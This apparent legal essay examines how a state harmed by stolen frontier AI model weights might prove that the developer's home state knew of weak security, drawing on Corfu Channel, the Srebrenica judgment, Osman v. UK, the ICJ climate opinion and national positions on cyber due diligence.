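# Proving That a State Knew It Was Failing to Secure AI Model Weights: Knowledge, Burden of Proof and Evidence

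## The claim and what would have to be proved

International law can hold a state responsible for harm that someone else caused. If a state knew of a danger on its territory and took no reasonable steps to address it, the injured state may claim compensation. Lawyers developed this idea for problems such as sea mines and river pollution, and in recent years governments have argued about whether it also covers hacking.

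Suppose a thief copies a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, from a private company's computers, and someone then uses the copy to attack another country. That country (the claimant state) may never identify the thief, but it may well be able to work out which company built the model. It could then argue that the company's home state (the respondent state) knew how weak the company's security was and did too little to make the company improve it. No state has yet brought a claim like this.

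### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored in a very large file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that a thief therefore gets the capabilities without doing any of the research. The theft could wipe out what may be years of a country's technological lead.

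That loss falls on the developer and its home state, but other countries have to worry about what the thief does next. A developer that keeps its weights private lets customers use the model only through its own service, where it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It loses that control over a stolen copy. Thieves can also strip out the safeguards built into the model itself, and nobody can recall the weights once they are stolen, as the international lawyer Kurosaki notes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). Tricking a model with clever prompts is a smaller problem because it may produce unsafe behaviour for a while but does not give the trickster an unrestricted copy.

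How much harm a copy could do depends on the model. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards used in finance, communications and national security. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat, but any government that relies on that encryption has an interest in who else can run their models.

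Mehta, relaying a *Financial Times* report of December 2026, also writes that security assessments put both companies at or below level 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Security at that level may keep out criminals but might not stop highly skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic had acknowledged much the same in its risk report in August.

### The record on weight theft

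The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also warned that data centres might not withstand the strongest attackers.

A year later the statement needs a qualification, because Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for other businesses, was breached twice. On October 6, 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. Its first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On November 9 it corrected this, saying that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack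 in Weeks* (2026). A Taiwanese report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), refers more explicitly to incomplete model weights. The second breach came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers got into the provider on October 23 and reached those machines the next day.

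This is quite different from the case that worries governments. The models were unfinished and belonged to Fireworks' customers, and the company blamed the first breach on a criminal group that was after money. The accounts establish that intruders had access to weights, but not that they took a usable copy. Nothing on the public record up to early December 2026 confirms the theft of a frontier developer's complete weights.

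The lack of a confirmed theft is limited evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the system keeps working normally. Fireworks needed about a month and an outside forensic firm to report that intruders had reached its customers' models. An intelligence service trying to hide its theft would presumably be harder to catch than a gang that ran its own jobs on the victim's machines.

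### Why the claim goes against the home state

The thief is the obvious wrongdoer, but a case against it would be hard to bring or prove. It may never be identified, or it may be a criminal gang, which no one can sue in a court for states. If it is a foreign government, it will deny everything, and the best evidence against it is likely to be secret. Several governments value the duty to control one's own territory for this reason. *Due diligence*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, collects many national positions on the duty. In its 2024 position, the Czech Republic says the duty applies in particular where the harmful activity cannot be attributed to a state or there is too little evidence to do so. The African Union makes a similar point about the technical difficulty of tracing attacks.

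Suing the developer under international law would not work either, since the duty lies on states. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract about cloud companies and AI-enabled harm, expressly avoids claiming that private providers bear a general duty of this kind. It examines how a state can meet its own duty by regulating them, for example by making them identify customers and keep records. The same reasoning applies to developers. Their home state can set security requirements and inspect, so a claimant can blame the state for doing neither. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Mehta quotes, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" on security.

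The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, can decide a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction.

### The rule and the doubts about it

A claimant would start from the rule in the ICJ's *Corfu Channel* judgment (1949). On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and people were killed. Britain first suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but offered no evidence. It then argued that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, which the Court found unproven. Finally, it argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court agreed, inferring Albania's knowledge from the circumstances.

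The Court never learned who laid the minefield, but it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the British ships, which Albanian lookouts had reported almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court based this duty to warn partly on every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers now discuss this obligation as due diligence, a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm to other states from one's territory. A state can meet this duty even if its measures fail.

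Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE holds that it does and lists twelve states that agree, including France, Germany, Japan and Australia. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is on neither list. China declared in 2021 that no state shall knowingly allow its territory, or data under its government's control, to be used against others' "national security or interests". That language is broad, but it is unclear how China would interpret it if another state brought a claim against it.

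Even the states that accept the duty disagree about when it starts, and I expect much of the legal dispute over model weights to be about that.

The CCDCOE analysis finds no duty of prevention, and Canada refers to stopping activities that are under way or imminent. Austria, Costa Rica and the African Union include prevention. In most cyberattacks, a state that reacts late can still limit the harm, for instance by shutting down a server. Once a thief has the weights, there is little left to stop, so a duty that begins only when the theft is under way would require almost nothing of the home state.

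A respondent would also argue that the *Corfu Channel* rule does not fit the facts, because it covers acts against the rights of *other* states. When hackers copy a company's weights, they first wrong the company and perhaps its home state. The attack on the claimant comes later and may run entirely on computers in a third country.

Even the theft itself has an unsettled legal status. Kurosaki sorts governments into three camps:

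- France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by a state to another state's networks as a violation of sovereignty.
- Most Western states require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions, and copying a file causes none of these.
- The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is yet a rule of this kind, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

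Whichever camp is right, the state with a complaint about the break-in is the respondent. The claimant's networks were not touched at that stage.

The claimant has two decent answers. The first comes from *Corfu Channel*, where the ICJ said that laying the mines without Albania's consent would have been a very serious violation of its sovereignty, but still held Albania responsible. So a state can be a victim and still owe others a warning. The comparison is imperfect, because the British ships struck the mines in Albanian waters, while stolen weights would do their damage elsewhere.

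The other answer is to rely on a duty to prevent significant harm across borders, which Costa Rica treats as separate from the *Corfu Channel* rule. In its view, the duty applies even if the activity causing the harm is lawful, as training and storing a powerful model normally is, and covers non-physical harm through digital technology. It is unclear how many other states would go that far.

### The facts to prove

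Assuming the duty applies, the claimant would have to establish that:

1. the weights leaked;
2. they came from a developer under the respondent's jurisdiction;
3. the respondent knew, or should have known, of the danger;
4. it failed to take reasonable measures;
5. harm to the claimant followed.

The claim fails if any one of these is missing. Jurisdiction may be harder to establish than it looks. At Fireworks, the models belonged to customers and were held by a hosting company, which rented machines from a cloud provider. Those businesses could easily be in three different countries, and each government could say that the others were responsible.

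Being generally aware that AI companies attract spies is very different from knowing that a particular company could not keep them out.

What counts as a reasonable measure depends on the state and on the risk. Austria expects the care of an average "good government" and says this standard may change with new technology. The African Union considers a state's technical capabilities and money, so a rich state that is home to AI companies would have fewer excuses. Neither Austria nor the Czech Republic expects a state to monitor all networks all the time. For AI companies, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official whom Mehta cites, recommends isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. These steps could slow the development of new models, and a respondent state would probably argue that it had weighed security against that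 delay.

The harm must also be grave enough. The Czech Republic requires serious adverse consequences, and Denmark requires significant harm, meaning more than inconvenience or minor disruption. In the Czech view, the harm need not be physical, and disruption of critical infrastructure can be enough. The claimant must then connect the harm to the theft. If the attackers could have done the same harm with a model that anyone can download, the respondent will argue that the theft made no difference.

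How hard this is to prove depends on the rules of evidence. The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact is not established. The standard of proof is how sure the court must be before it treats a fact as established. Circumstantial evidence supports a disputed point indirectly, by letting the court infer it from other facts. A claimant would need a good deal of this evidence because the respondent holds the files that show what it knew.

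## How the court inferred Albania's knowledge in Corfu Channel

In 1949, Britain also had no direct evidence that Albania's government knew about the mines, but it won at the International Court of Justice by eleven votes to five. Some steps in the Court's reasoning were stronger than others.

### The explosions and the minefield

On October 22, 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north from Corfu through a channel that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked again in early 1945. Off the Albanian port of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine. The *Volage* took her in tow and hit another. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later, on November 13, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines of a German type, the GY, in the same part of the channel. (The Court later held that this sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied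 on what the minesweepers had found.)

Before considering who knew about the minefield, the Court had to establish that it had caused the explosions. Albania suggested that the ships had hit stray floating mines, or that someone had laid the field after October 22. Court-appointed naval experts ruled out floating mines because the damage pointed to moored mines with about 600 pounds of explosive each. If the field was laid later, at least two other moored mines must have survived all the earlier sweeps, and the two destroyers must have hit them close together. The Court found this "too improbable to be accepted".

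At the hearing, Albania's lawyers conceded that the mines had been laid recently. This later hurt Albania's case, because it meant that someone had laid them while Albania was watching the strait closely.

### Britain's three explanations

Britain barely argued that Albania itself had laid the mines, since Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats.

Britain put much more work into showing that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness was Karel Kovacic, a former lieutenant-commander in the Yugoslav navy. He testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at Sibenik, and that the ships left around October 18 and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court sent two of its experts to Sibenik to check what he could have seen. They found that he could have watched the loading from a passing launch, but that he could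 not have seen the moored ships from the terrace where he said he had stood that evening.

The Court declined to decide whether Kovacic was honest. Even if he was, his seeing mines loaded in one port did not prove that the ships laid them off another. Kovacic had only second-hand information about the minelaying itself. Krylov (1949), the Soviet judge, explained in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Krylov* that Kovacic had heard about it from an officer he refused to name, who had heard about it from another officer. Krylov called this "hearsay in the second degree".

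Britain also pointed to Yugoslavia's supposed stock of GY mines and its treaty of friendship with Albania. The Court found that the stock was unproven and did not consider the treaty evidence of a joint crime. It held that such a grave accusation needed more certainty than Britain had supplied.

The remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania's counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had learned of the mines in time to warn ships, so this part of the case depended on what Albania knew and when.

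### The rule on proof

The Court first found that a minefield in Albanian waters did not by itself show that Albania knew about it. A state's control over its territory does not mean that it "necessarily knew, or ought to have known" of every unlawful act there, or who committed it. Control also does not shift the burden of proof, so Albania did not have to prove its ignorance. But the Court thought that a state in this position may have to give some explanation.

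A state's exclusive control of its territory does affect how the victim state can prove its case, because it keeps the victim away from the evidence. The Court therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". It gave special weight to facts that are linked together and lead logically to a single conclusion. The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

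The Court was flexible about the kind of evidence it would accept but, at least on paper, strict about how convincing that evidence had to be. The international lawyer Quincy Wright (1949), in *The Corfu Channel Case*, thought that this flexibility "had the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". He was partly right, because once Britain had shown how closely Albania watched the strait, Albania badly needed to explain how its guards had missed the minelaying. But the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive, and the Court held that Britain had proved its case.

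### Albania's conduct

The Court relied on two groups of facts. One was Albania's behaviour before and after the explosions.

Albania openly guarded the strait. From May 1946 it insisted that foreign ships get permission before entering its waters. On May 15 a coastal battery fired at two British cruisers for 12 minutes, without hitting them. On October 29, a week after the explosions, a tug and barges belonging to UNRRA, an international relief agency, also came under fire. Captain Ali Shtino, who stood in for the coastal commander for about two weeks just before the explosions, testified that the look-out posts had orders to tell him of "every movement" in the channel.

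Both sides agreed that the mines had been laid recently, so they must have been laid during Albania's watch. The Court thought this made Albania's claim of ignorance "somewhat improbable" from the start.

The court also considered Albania's reaction. On November 13, the day of the British sweep, Albania sent the UN Secretary-General a telegram that protested about British ships in its waters but did not mention the minefield. A second telegram, on November 27, repeated the accusations against Britain and again did not complain about the mines. Albania did not warn shipping of the danger or open an investigation, whereas Greece had immediately set up a commission to look into the explosions.

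The Court could not reconcile this conduct with ignorance of the minelaying, but the conduct would make sense if Albania knew of it and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

Albania's watch is better evidence of its knowledge than its silence, because the watch took place before the ships were hit. A government that first heard of the minefield in November, and suspected that a friendly country had laid it, might also have kept quiet. Its silence would then be weak evidence of what it knew on October 22.

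### The tests at Saranda

The other group of facts concerned what Albanian guards could have seen from the coast. Three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, studied the question for the Court. They concluded that the minelayers had carefully placed two rows of mines, which would have kept them in the area for two to two and a half hours. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. In daylight, the experts wrote, the Albanian authorities must have noticed. They were less sure about a night operation, so the Court sent them to Saranda to investigate. (The Norwegian was too ill to travel.)

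On January 28, 1949, the experts tested whether a ship laying the mines could be seen or heard from shore. One sailed a motor ship along the line of the eastern row of mines while the other watched from St George's Monastery, on a hill above the strait. The ship was hard to see because it was only 27 metres long, sat low in the water, had no bridge or funnel, and sailed without lights on a moonless night. The International Court of Justice recorded that the observers heard the engine at 1,800 metres, sighted the ship at 670 metres and could still see it at about 1,900 metres. Trees partly blocked the line of sight, which helps explain why they heard the ship well before they saw it. The experts added that real minelayers would usually give off smoke and show some light while working.

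Albanian officials told the experts that the soldiers at the monastery slept at night and kept watch only during the day. The experts doubted this. When they arrived that day, the door was shut and the officials could not get the soldiers inside to open it, so the party had to force its way in. That night, two soldiers with rifles stopped the observers on their way up the hill.

The experts considered it "indisputable" that the guards must have noticed the minelaying, provided that a normal look-out was kept at Cape Kiephali, Denta Point and the monastery, the guards had binoculars, and the weather was normal.

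Britain could not prove that there had been a post at Denta Point in 1946. The experts had found trenches there and a newspaper from September 1948, but this did not show that guards had been there two years earlier. The Court therefore relied on the other two posts, which Albania had admitted existed. It held that guards at one of them, Cape Kiephali, would have seen ships laying mines from north to south, and that guards at both posts would have seen ships laying them from south to north.

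The experts' written answers to the judges' questions complicate this. Assuming a normal look-out and normal weather, the experts compared what observers at each post would have noticed if the ships came from and returned to the north, and if they came from and returned to the south.

| Ships came from and returned to | Direction of minelaying | Cape Kiephali | Monastery | Denta Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
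| North | North to south | Would see | Might not see | Must have seen |
| North | South to north | Would see | Would see | Must have seen |
| South | North to south | Would not see | Might not see | Must have seen |
| South | South to north | Would not see | Must have seen | Must have seen |

The Court's findings fit ships that came from the north. If the ships came from the south and laid the mines from north to south, both admitted posts might have missed them. The experts thought that ships returning north would prefer to start at the southern end, to avoid crossing their own minefield. By the same reasoning, ships returning south would prefer to start at the northern end.

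The Court did not address this possibility in its reasons. It could not have ruled the possibility out on the ground that the ships were Yugoslav and came from the north, because it had found that the minelayers were unknown. The coastal evidence was therefore weaker than the judgment suggests, and the Court's conclusion depends quite heavily on Albania's conduct.

### Actual knowledge, proved indirectly

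The Court nevertheless concluded that the minelaying "could not have been accomplished without the knowledge of the Albanian Government". This is a finding of actual knowledge, although Britain proved it indirectly. The Court did not find constructive knowledge, which would mean that Albania was unaware of the mines but should have known about them.

In its reasoning, the Court uses the words "ought to have known" only where it explains what control over territory does *not* prove. The same is true of "connu ou dû connaître" in the authoritative French text, the International Court of Justice's *Affaire du Détroit de Corfou (Fond)* (1949). People who cite the case for a "should have known" test can easily miss this.

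Britain had not asked for a finding of constructive knowledge either. Its counsel formally declared that Albania was not responsible unless it knew about the mines, according to *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha (translation)* (Badawi Pasha, 1949). When Wright calls Albania negligent, he means that it failed to warn ships and look for the culprits once it knew.

The Court did not need to establish exactly when Albania found out about the mines, because even if they were laid on the latest possible date, the night before the explosions, Albania's coastguards could have warned the British ships as they approached. Albania might not have had time to notify all shipping.

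### The judges who disagreed

The five judges who voted against holding Albania responsible came from Yugoslavia, Poland, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Egypt. Most of their objections were about the evidence. Egypt was the only one of these countries without a communist government, and its judge, Badawi Pasha, made many of the same objections as the other four, which suggests that Cold War loyalties don't fully explain the dissents.

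Judge Zoričić of Yugoslavia pointed out that the Court did not know the date of the minelaying or the weather that night. The experts defined "normal" weather as visibility of 20 miles, with no fog or rain. Badawi Pasha doubted that such weather was usual in the strait in October.

The experts gave a partial answer in their first report. To place two accurate rows of mines, the crews had to take bearings from landmarks on the coast, which required reasonably good visibility. They added that it is much easier to see things when looking out to sea than when looking towards land. So a night dark enough to hide the ships from the guards would probably have made the minelaying very difficult.

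Zoričić also argued that guards at the two posts Albania admitted having could have seen ships passing but not mines being laid. The monastery was 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, and in the test the observers lost sight of the ship at about 1,900 metres. Krylov added that the test observers were expecting the ship and knew exactly when it had left port.

This seems to me the best objection. Guards ordered to report every movement should have reported unknown ships that spent two hours in waters that foreigners needed permission to enter. But Albania could have known the ships were in the strait without knowing that they had left mines behind.

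Zoričić and Krylov both warned against reading much into the behaviour of a new, inexperienced government. Krylov noted that Albania had no experts in international law to help with its diplomatic letters. Badawi Pasha observed that an innocent person under suspicion may also act awkwardly or protest too much. He thought a state's behaviour has even more possible explanations, because it may reflect internal compromises or advice from abroad.

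Inexperience could explain Albania's clumsy letters and perhaps the lack of an inquiry. It is a less convincing explanation for why Albania twice protested to the United Nations about British ships without mentioning the mines.

Badawi Pasha thought the Court had contradicted itself. It had found Britain's facts insufficient to prove that Albania connived with Yugoslavia, yet it relied on the same facts to find that Albania knew.

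Knowledge is easier to prove than connivance, because conniving in a minelaying operation requires agreeing to it as well as knowing about it. Evidence that doesn't prove an agreement may therefore still prove knowledge.

He was more convincing when he said that, without connivance, Albania's knowledge depended on whether the local guards saw the minelaying. If the two governments had made a secret deal, Albania's leaders could have known even if no guard saw anything. Without a deal, they needed another source of information, most obviously the guards on the coast. By the end of the case, Britain's counsel had accepted that the guards might have seen and heard nothing.

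Krylov doubted that indirect evidence of this kind could be enough to hold a state responsible. "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities," he wrote. Badawi Pasha accepted circumstantial evidence in principle, but only where any other explanation would be astonishing. He thought the evidence raised a strong suspicion that Albania knew but did not prove it.

### Whether carelessness would have been enough

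Some judges also considered whether Albania could be responsible for failing to notice the mines. Krylov thought this would require fault, and he found none in how Albania, a small country with limited resources, had organised its coastal watch. Badawi Pasha denied that states have any general duty to keep watch along their coasts. Even if they did, he wrote, a court would have to consider the state's resources and organisation, and the claimant would have to show that the lack of vigilance caused the explosions.

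In *Dissenting Opinion by Dr. Ečer*, Ečer (1949), whom Albania had appointed to sit in the case, wanted the Court to state expressly that Albania's complicity had not been established. He treated the failure to notify shipping or warn the British ships as a separate basis for the claim.

Azevedo (1949), by contrast, wrote in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Azevedo* that he was taking "a different road" to "the same goal". Despite the opinion's title, Wright does not list him among the judges who voted against Albania's responsibility. Azevedo relied on fault, arguing that states owe one another a certain standard of conduct, even where no treaty spells it out, and that this standard changes with the conditions of international life.

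Azevedo also described a growing tendency to presume fault. Under this approach, the victim has to prove only the damage and its cause. The defendant is then responsible unless it can attribute the damage to a third party, the victim or an event beyond its control. He thought international law had even more reason to accept this tendency than private law did.

Such a presumption would greatly help a state harmed by stolen model weights, because the respondent would have to explain itself. But it is one judge's opinion, and the Court expressly refused to shift the burden of proof merely because a state controls its territory.

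The majority found Albania responsible because it watched the strait so closely that it must have known. Krylov reported that some judges thought it responsible because it had *not* watched closely enough. He called these positions diametrically opposed, and as accounts of the facts they are. But if the law accepts both, a respondent can be hurt by evidence that it was vigilant, which suggests that it knew, and also by evidence that it was not, which suggests that it was careless.

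### From a coast to a company's network

A claimant in a case about model weights could copy Britain's argument about Albania's conduct. If the home state has said publicly that it supervises its AI developers closely and receives regular reports on their security, it will be harder for that state to claim that it did not know how poor the security was. Its behaviour after a theft could also matter, for instance if it angrily rejected the accusation but showed no interest in finding the thief.

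Evidence like that from Saranda is much harder to obtain in a case about model weights. Soldiers could see the strait from a hilltop, and because they worked for the state, the state knew what they reported. A government normally cannot see the data moving through a private company's network. The company's employees monitor it, and the government learns what they have seen only if someone tells it or its inspectors ask.

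Experts could still run something like the Saranda test. They could rebuild the company's network, copy a large file out of it and check whether the alarms went off. If the alarms did go off, the test would show only what the company should have noticed. The claimant would still need evidence that the information reached the government, such as an incident report, an inspection or a warning from an intelligence agency.

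The two situations also differ in what the state has to know. Albania knew about a particular minefield, which was already in place and could sink the next ship to pass. Weak security is a vaguer danger that can last for years without anyone exploiting it. The closest parallel to Albania would be a government that learns that someone has already stolen a dangerous model and fails to warn the countries at risk.

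## What the state must have known

A government can know a great deal about the risk of theft without knowing about the vulnerability the thief used. Whether it is then responsible depends on what it must have known and how certain it must have been.

Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which Britain proved by inference in *Corfu Channel*, from constructive knowledge, which means that officials should have been aware even if nobody can show that they were. They have no settled terms for the different things a state might know about, although for model weights, what the state must have known about probably matters more than the degree of certainty required.

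### Four things a state might know about

A court could require knowledge of any of these:

- a theft under way, meaning that someone is copying the weights or is about to;
- a specific weakness at one developer;
- the general risk that thieves can steal weights from AI companies;
- the harm that stolen weights would do.

Knowledge of the general risk is easy to prove, because experts, former officials and the companies themselves have described it in public. Some of these warnings name a company. Anthropic's admission about its own security, for example, is more specific than a warning that spies are interested in AI, but it does not identify a particular vulnerability.

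Proving that the state knew about a specific weakness is much harder. Often only the company's security staff know about it, and they have good reasons to keep it quiet. Even they may not notice a theft while it is happening.

A government's knowledge of the possible harm depends on the model and on who has tested it. US officials revealed what OpenAI's and Anthropic's software could do to encryption, so the United States could hardly deny knowing that a stolen copy might be dangerous. A government that has never examined its companies' models could more plausibly deny knowing this.

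Suppose a government knew that foreign spies wanted its companies' AI models, and had tested one company's model and found it dangerous. It did not know that a contractor's password gave access to the servers where that company kept the model's weights. A thief used the password to steal the weights, and the company noticed four months later.

| What the state had to know about | If only actual knowledge counts | If constructive knowledge is enough |
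|---|---|---|
| The theft under way | Not proved | Probably not proved, since even the company missed it |
| The contractor's password | Not proved | Depends on whether the state should have inspected |
| The general risk of theft | Proved | Proved |
| The harm the weights could do | Proved | Proved |

The respondent would object that knowing about the general risk can't be enough. Every government with an AI industry has heard that spies want its models, so every such government would always meet the knowledge requirement, and the requirement would protect none of them. The claimant could accept this. Governments that license dams and chemical plants also always know that these can fail, and not knowing about one loose valve is a poor excuse for having no safety rules. The dispute would then be about whether the state's rules were reasonable.

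### A serious risk: Srebrenica

In July 1995, during the Bosnian war, Bosnian Serb forces took the enclave of Srebrenica and killed thousands of Muslim men and boys. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued the neighbouring Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which had close political, military and financial links with those forces, for complicity in genocide and for failing to prevent it.

The International Court of Justice (2007) set different knowledge requirements for complicity in genocide and failure to prevent it. Serbia would have been complicit only if its authorities were aware that genocide was about to happen or was under way. The duty to prevent begins earlier, when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide or "should normally have learned" of it, even if the state is not certain that genocide will happen.

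This difference decided the case. The Bosnian Serbs decided on the killings only shortly before carrying them out, mostly between July 13 and 16. Bosnia could not prove that anyone had told Belgrade about the decision, so the complicity claim failed. But the Court held that Belgrade "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk" once the Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy the enclave, and that Belgrade had done nothing to prevent the killings.

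The evidence for this was fairly modest. Belgrade's leaders knew how deeply the two communities in the area hated each other. On July 14 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Milošević that he was seriously concerned, and pressed him to let the UN refugee agency and the Red Cross reach the people of Srebrenica. Wesley Clark, an American general, later testified that Milošević claimed to have warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied telling Clark this. The Court had also ordered Belgrade in 1993 to ensure that forces under its influence did not commit genocide.

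Bildt's visit came after the killings had started, so it is better evidence of what Belgrade knew during the massacre than of what it knew when the forces moved in. Clark's conversation with Milošević took place months later, during peace talks. If Clark remembered it correctly, it is stronger evidence of what Belgrade knew beforehand, because Milošević would not have warned a commander against something he did not expect.

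Other judges drew different conclusions from the same record, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). Judge Tomka thought that Belgrade could not have prevented the massacre, because nobody had established that it knew of the plan in advance. Judge Keith found it proved that Belgrade knew what the killers intended, and would have held it complicit. Judge Skotnikov complained that the majority's duty to prevent was "hardly measurable at all in legal terms".

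A claimant in a case about model weights would want the Court to apply the serious-risk test again, but that might help less than it seems to. The risk at Srebrenica involved a particular army and a particular town, and the Court dated Belgrade's awareness from the decision to occupy that town, although the hatred was much older. A respondent could argue that knowing that spies are interested in AI is like knowing about the hatred. The claimant might then need evidence as specific as the decision to occupy, such as an intelligence report that a known hacking group had started targeting a named developer.

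The Court also expressly declined to lay down a rule for other duties of prevention, and confined itself to the Genocide Convention.

Even if the test carries over, proving knowledge may not bring compensation. Bosnia got only a declaration that Belgrade had broken its obligation, because the Court could not conclude that Belgrade would have averted the genocide if it had acted. A claimant that proves only that the respondent knew of a general risk could easily get the same result. To be compensated, it would have to show that ordinary security rules would have stopped the particular thief.

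### A real and immediate risk: Osman

Human rights law has a narrower test. In 1988 a London teacher named Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet Osman, a pupil he had become obsessed with, and Ahmet's father, Ali. The family argued that the police had ignored a year of warnings.

The test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A state fails in its duty to protect life if the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person from someone else's crimes, and did not do what could reasonably be expected of them. The British government argued that failing to see the risk should breach the duty only if it amounted to gross negligence or wilful disregard. The judges rejected this as too rigid, so ordinary carelessness can be enough.

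The family still lost. By May 1987 the school had met the police five times and had told them about the teacher's attachment to the boy, graffiti, the theft of school files and the teacher's change of name. Over the following months someone repeatedly vandalised the family's home. In December the teacher allegedly threatened to "do a sort of Hungerford", referring to the mass shooting in that English town in the summer.

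The judges could not find a moment when the police should have realised that the family's lives were in danger. Nothing linked Paget-Lewis to the vandalism, and a psychiatrist who had seen him three times did not think he was mentally ill. If he made the Hungerford threat at all, he was more likely to have meant the deputy headmaster. The family also said that the police had kept no records of the incidents. The judges thought that even if this was true, it had not stopped the police from seeing the danger, because a detective who later reviewed the whole file did not see it either.

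This test would favour a respondent state. Weak security can last for years, which makes it hard to call the risk immediate. Before the theft, nobody can identify the country that the thief will attack. And if a year of complaints about one man did not put the police on notice, a few general warnings about AI security would do little to put a state on notice.

Some of the European Court of Human Rights' reasons for caution don't apply to AI developers. The court cited the unpredictability of human conduct and the duty of the police to respect a suspect's rights, including the presumption of innocence. A regulator can order a company to tighten access to its servers without accusing or arresting anyone.

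The case also concerns a state's duty to people within its own jurisdiction. In a comment on cyber due diligence, the Indian think tank ORF notes that international courts have not extended the "ought to have known" standard beyond a few specific cases, and suggests that the standard could be harsh on authorities that deal with cyber activity.

### Foreseeable harm: the climate opinion

The most useful authority for a claimant is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion is not binding and concerns the duty to prevent significant environmental harm, but in it the Court explains in some detail what a careful state has to find out.

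In the Court's view, whether there is a risk of significant harm depends on how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. The more probable, foreseeable or severe the harm, the more a state must do. So a government that knows a stolen model could do enormous damage should take even a fairly small chance of theft seriously.

States must also "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess the risk. A state that lacks the resources to obtain that information or act on it may have an excuse. A state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", a phrase the Court took from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Whether a significant risk exists is an objective question, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by saying it sincerely believed there was none.

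Under this approach, knowledge of the general risk could be enough, and might even oblige the government to look for specific weaknesses. This is nearly the opposite of *Osman*, where the police could wait until the danger became specific.

The respondent could best answer that the science of climate change is unusually solid. The International Court of Justice called the risk "indisputably established" and relied on decades of work by the UN's climate panel. No comparable body of research exists on the theft of frontier models, and there is no confirmed case to study. But the passage about plausible indications applies to uncertain risks, and the warnings about AI security seem to qualify as such indications.

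It is less clear whether the duty covers digital harm at all. Costa Rica thinks it does, and *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) argues the same. The paper points out that the arbitrators in *Trail Smelter*, the 1941 case on cross-border air pollution that started this line of law, relied on precedents about weapons and the treatment of foreigners. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 draft rules on preventing cross-border harm cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment.

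Israel takes the opposite view in the statement that CCDCOE reproduces. It argues that a state normally controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is "mostly private and decentralized". This is a reasonable point about the internet as a whole, but it applies less well to frontier AI. A small number of companies develop frontier AI in very large data centres, which a government can find about as easily as a power plant.

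### What governments say about cyber operations

Governments have been more cautious about hacking. Much of the debate starts from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of experts set out how they thought existing international law applied to cyber operations. They accepted constructive knowledge, meaning that a state can breach its duty by failing to notice what it should have noticed. But they rejected any general duty to prevent future operations or to monitor networks. In their view, the duty covers only operations that are under way or, at most, imminent.

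Coco and de Souza Dias report that the experts drew this restriction from the duty to prevent genocide. That is an odd source, because the International Court of Justice said in the Srebrenica case that it would be absurd if the duty to prevent began only when the genocide did.

The experts' practical reasons were that prevention is technically difficult and monitoring threatens privacy. Coco and de Souza Dias reply that the duty requires of each state only what it is able to do. They add that countries including China, Japan and the United Kingdom already provide for some monitoring of cyber threats. In their view, the duty begins when a state knows or should know of a serious risk, even if the operation is still a long way off.

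The national positions that CCDCOE has collected, the newest of them from 2024, divide roughly like this:

| Position on knowledge | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| "Should have known" can be enough | African Union, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Refers to a state that is aware, without mentioning constructive knowledge | Australia, Canada |
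| Only actual knowledge should count, if there is a binding duty at all | New Zealand |
| No binding duty established | Israel, United Kingdom, United States |

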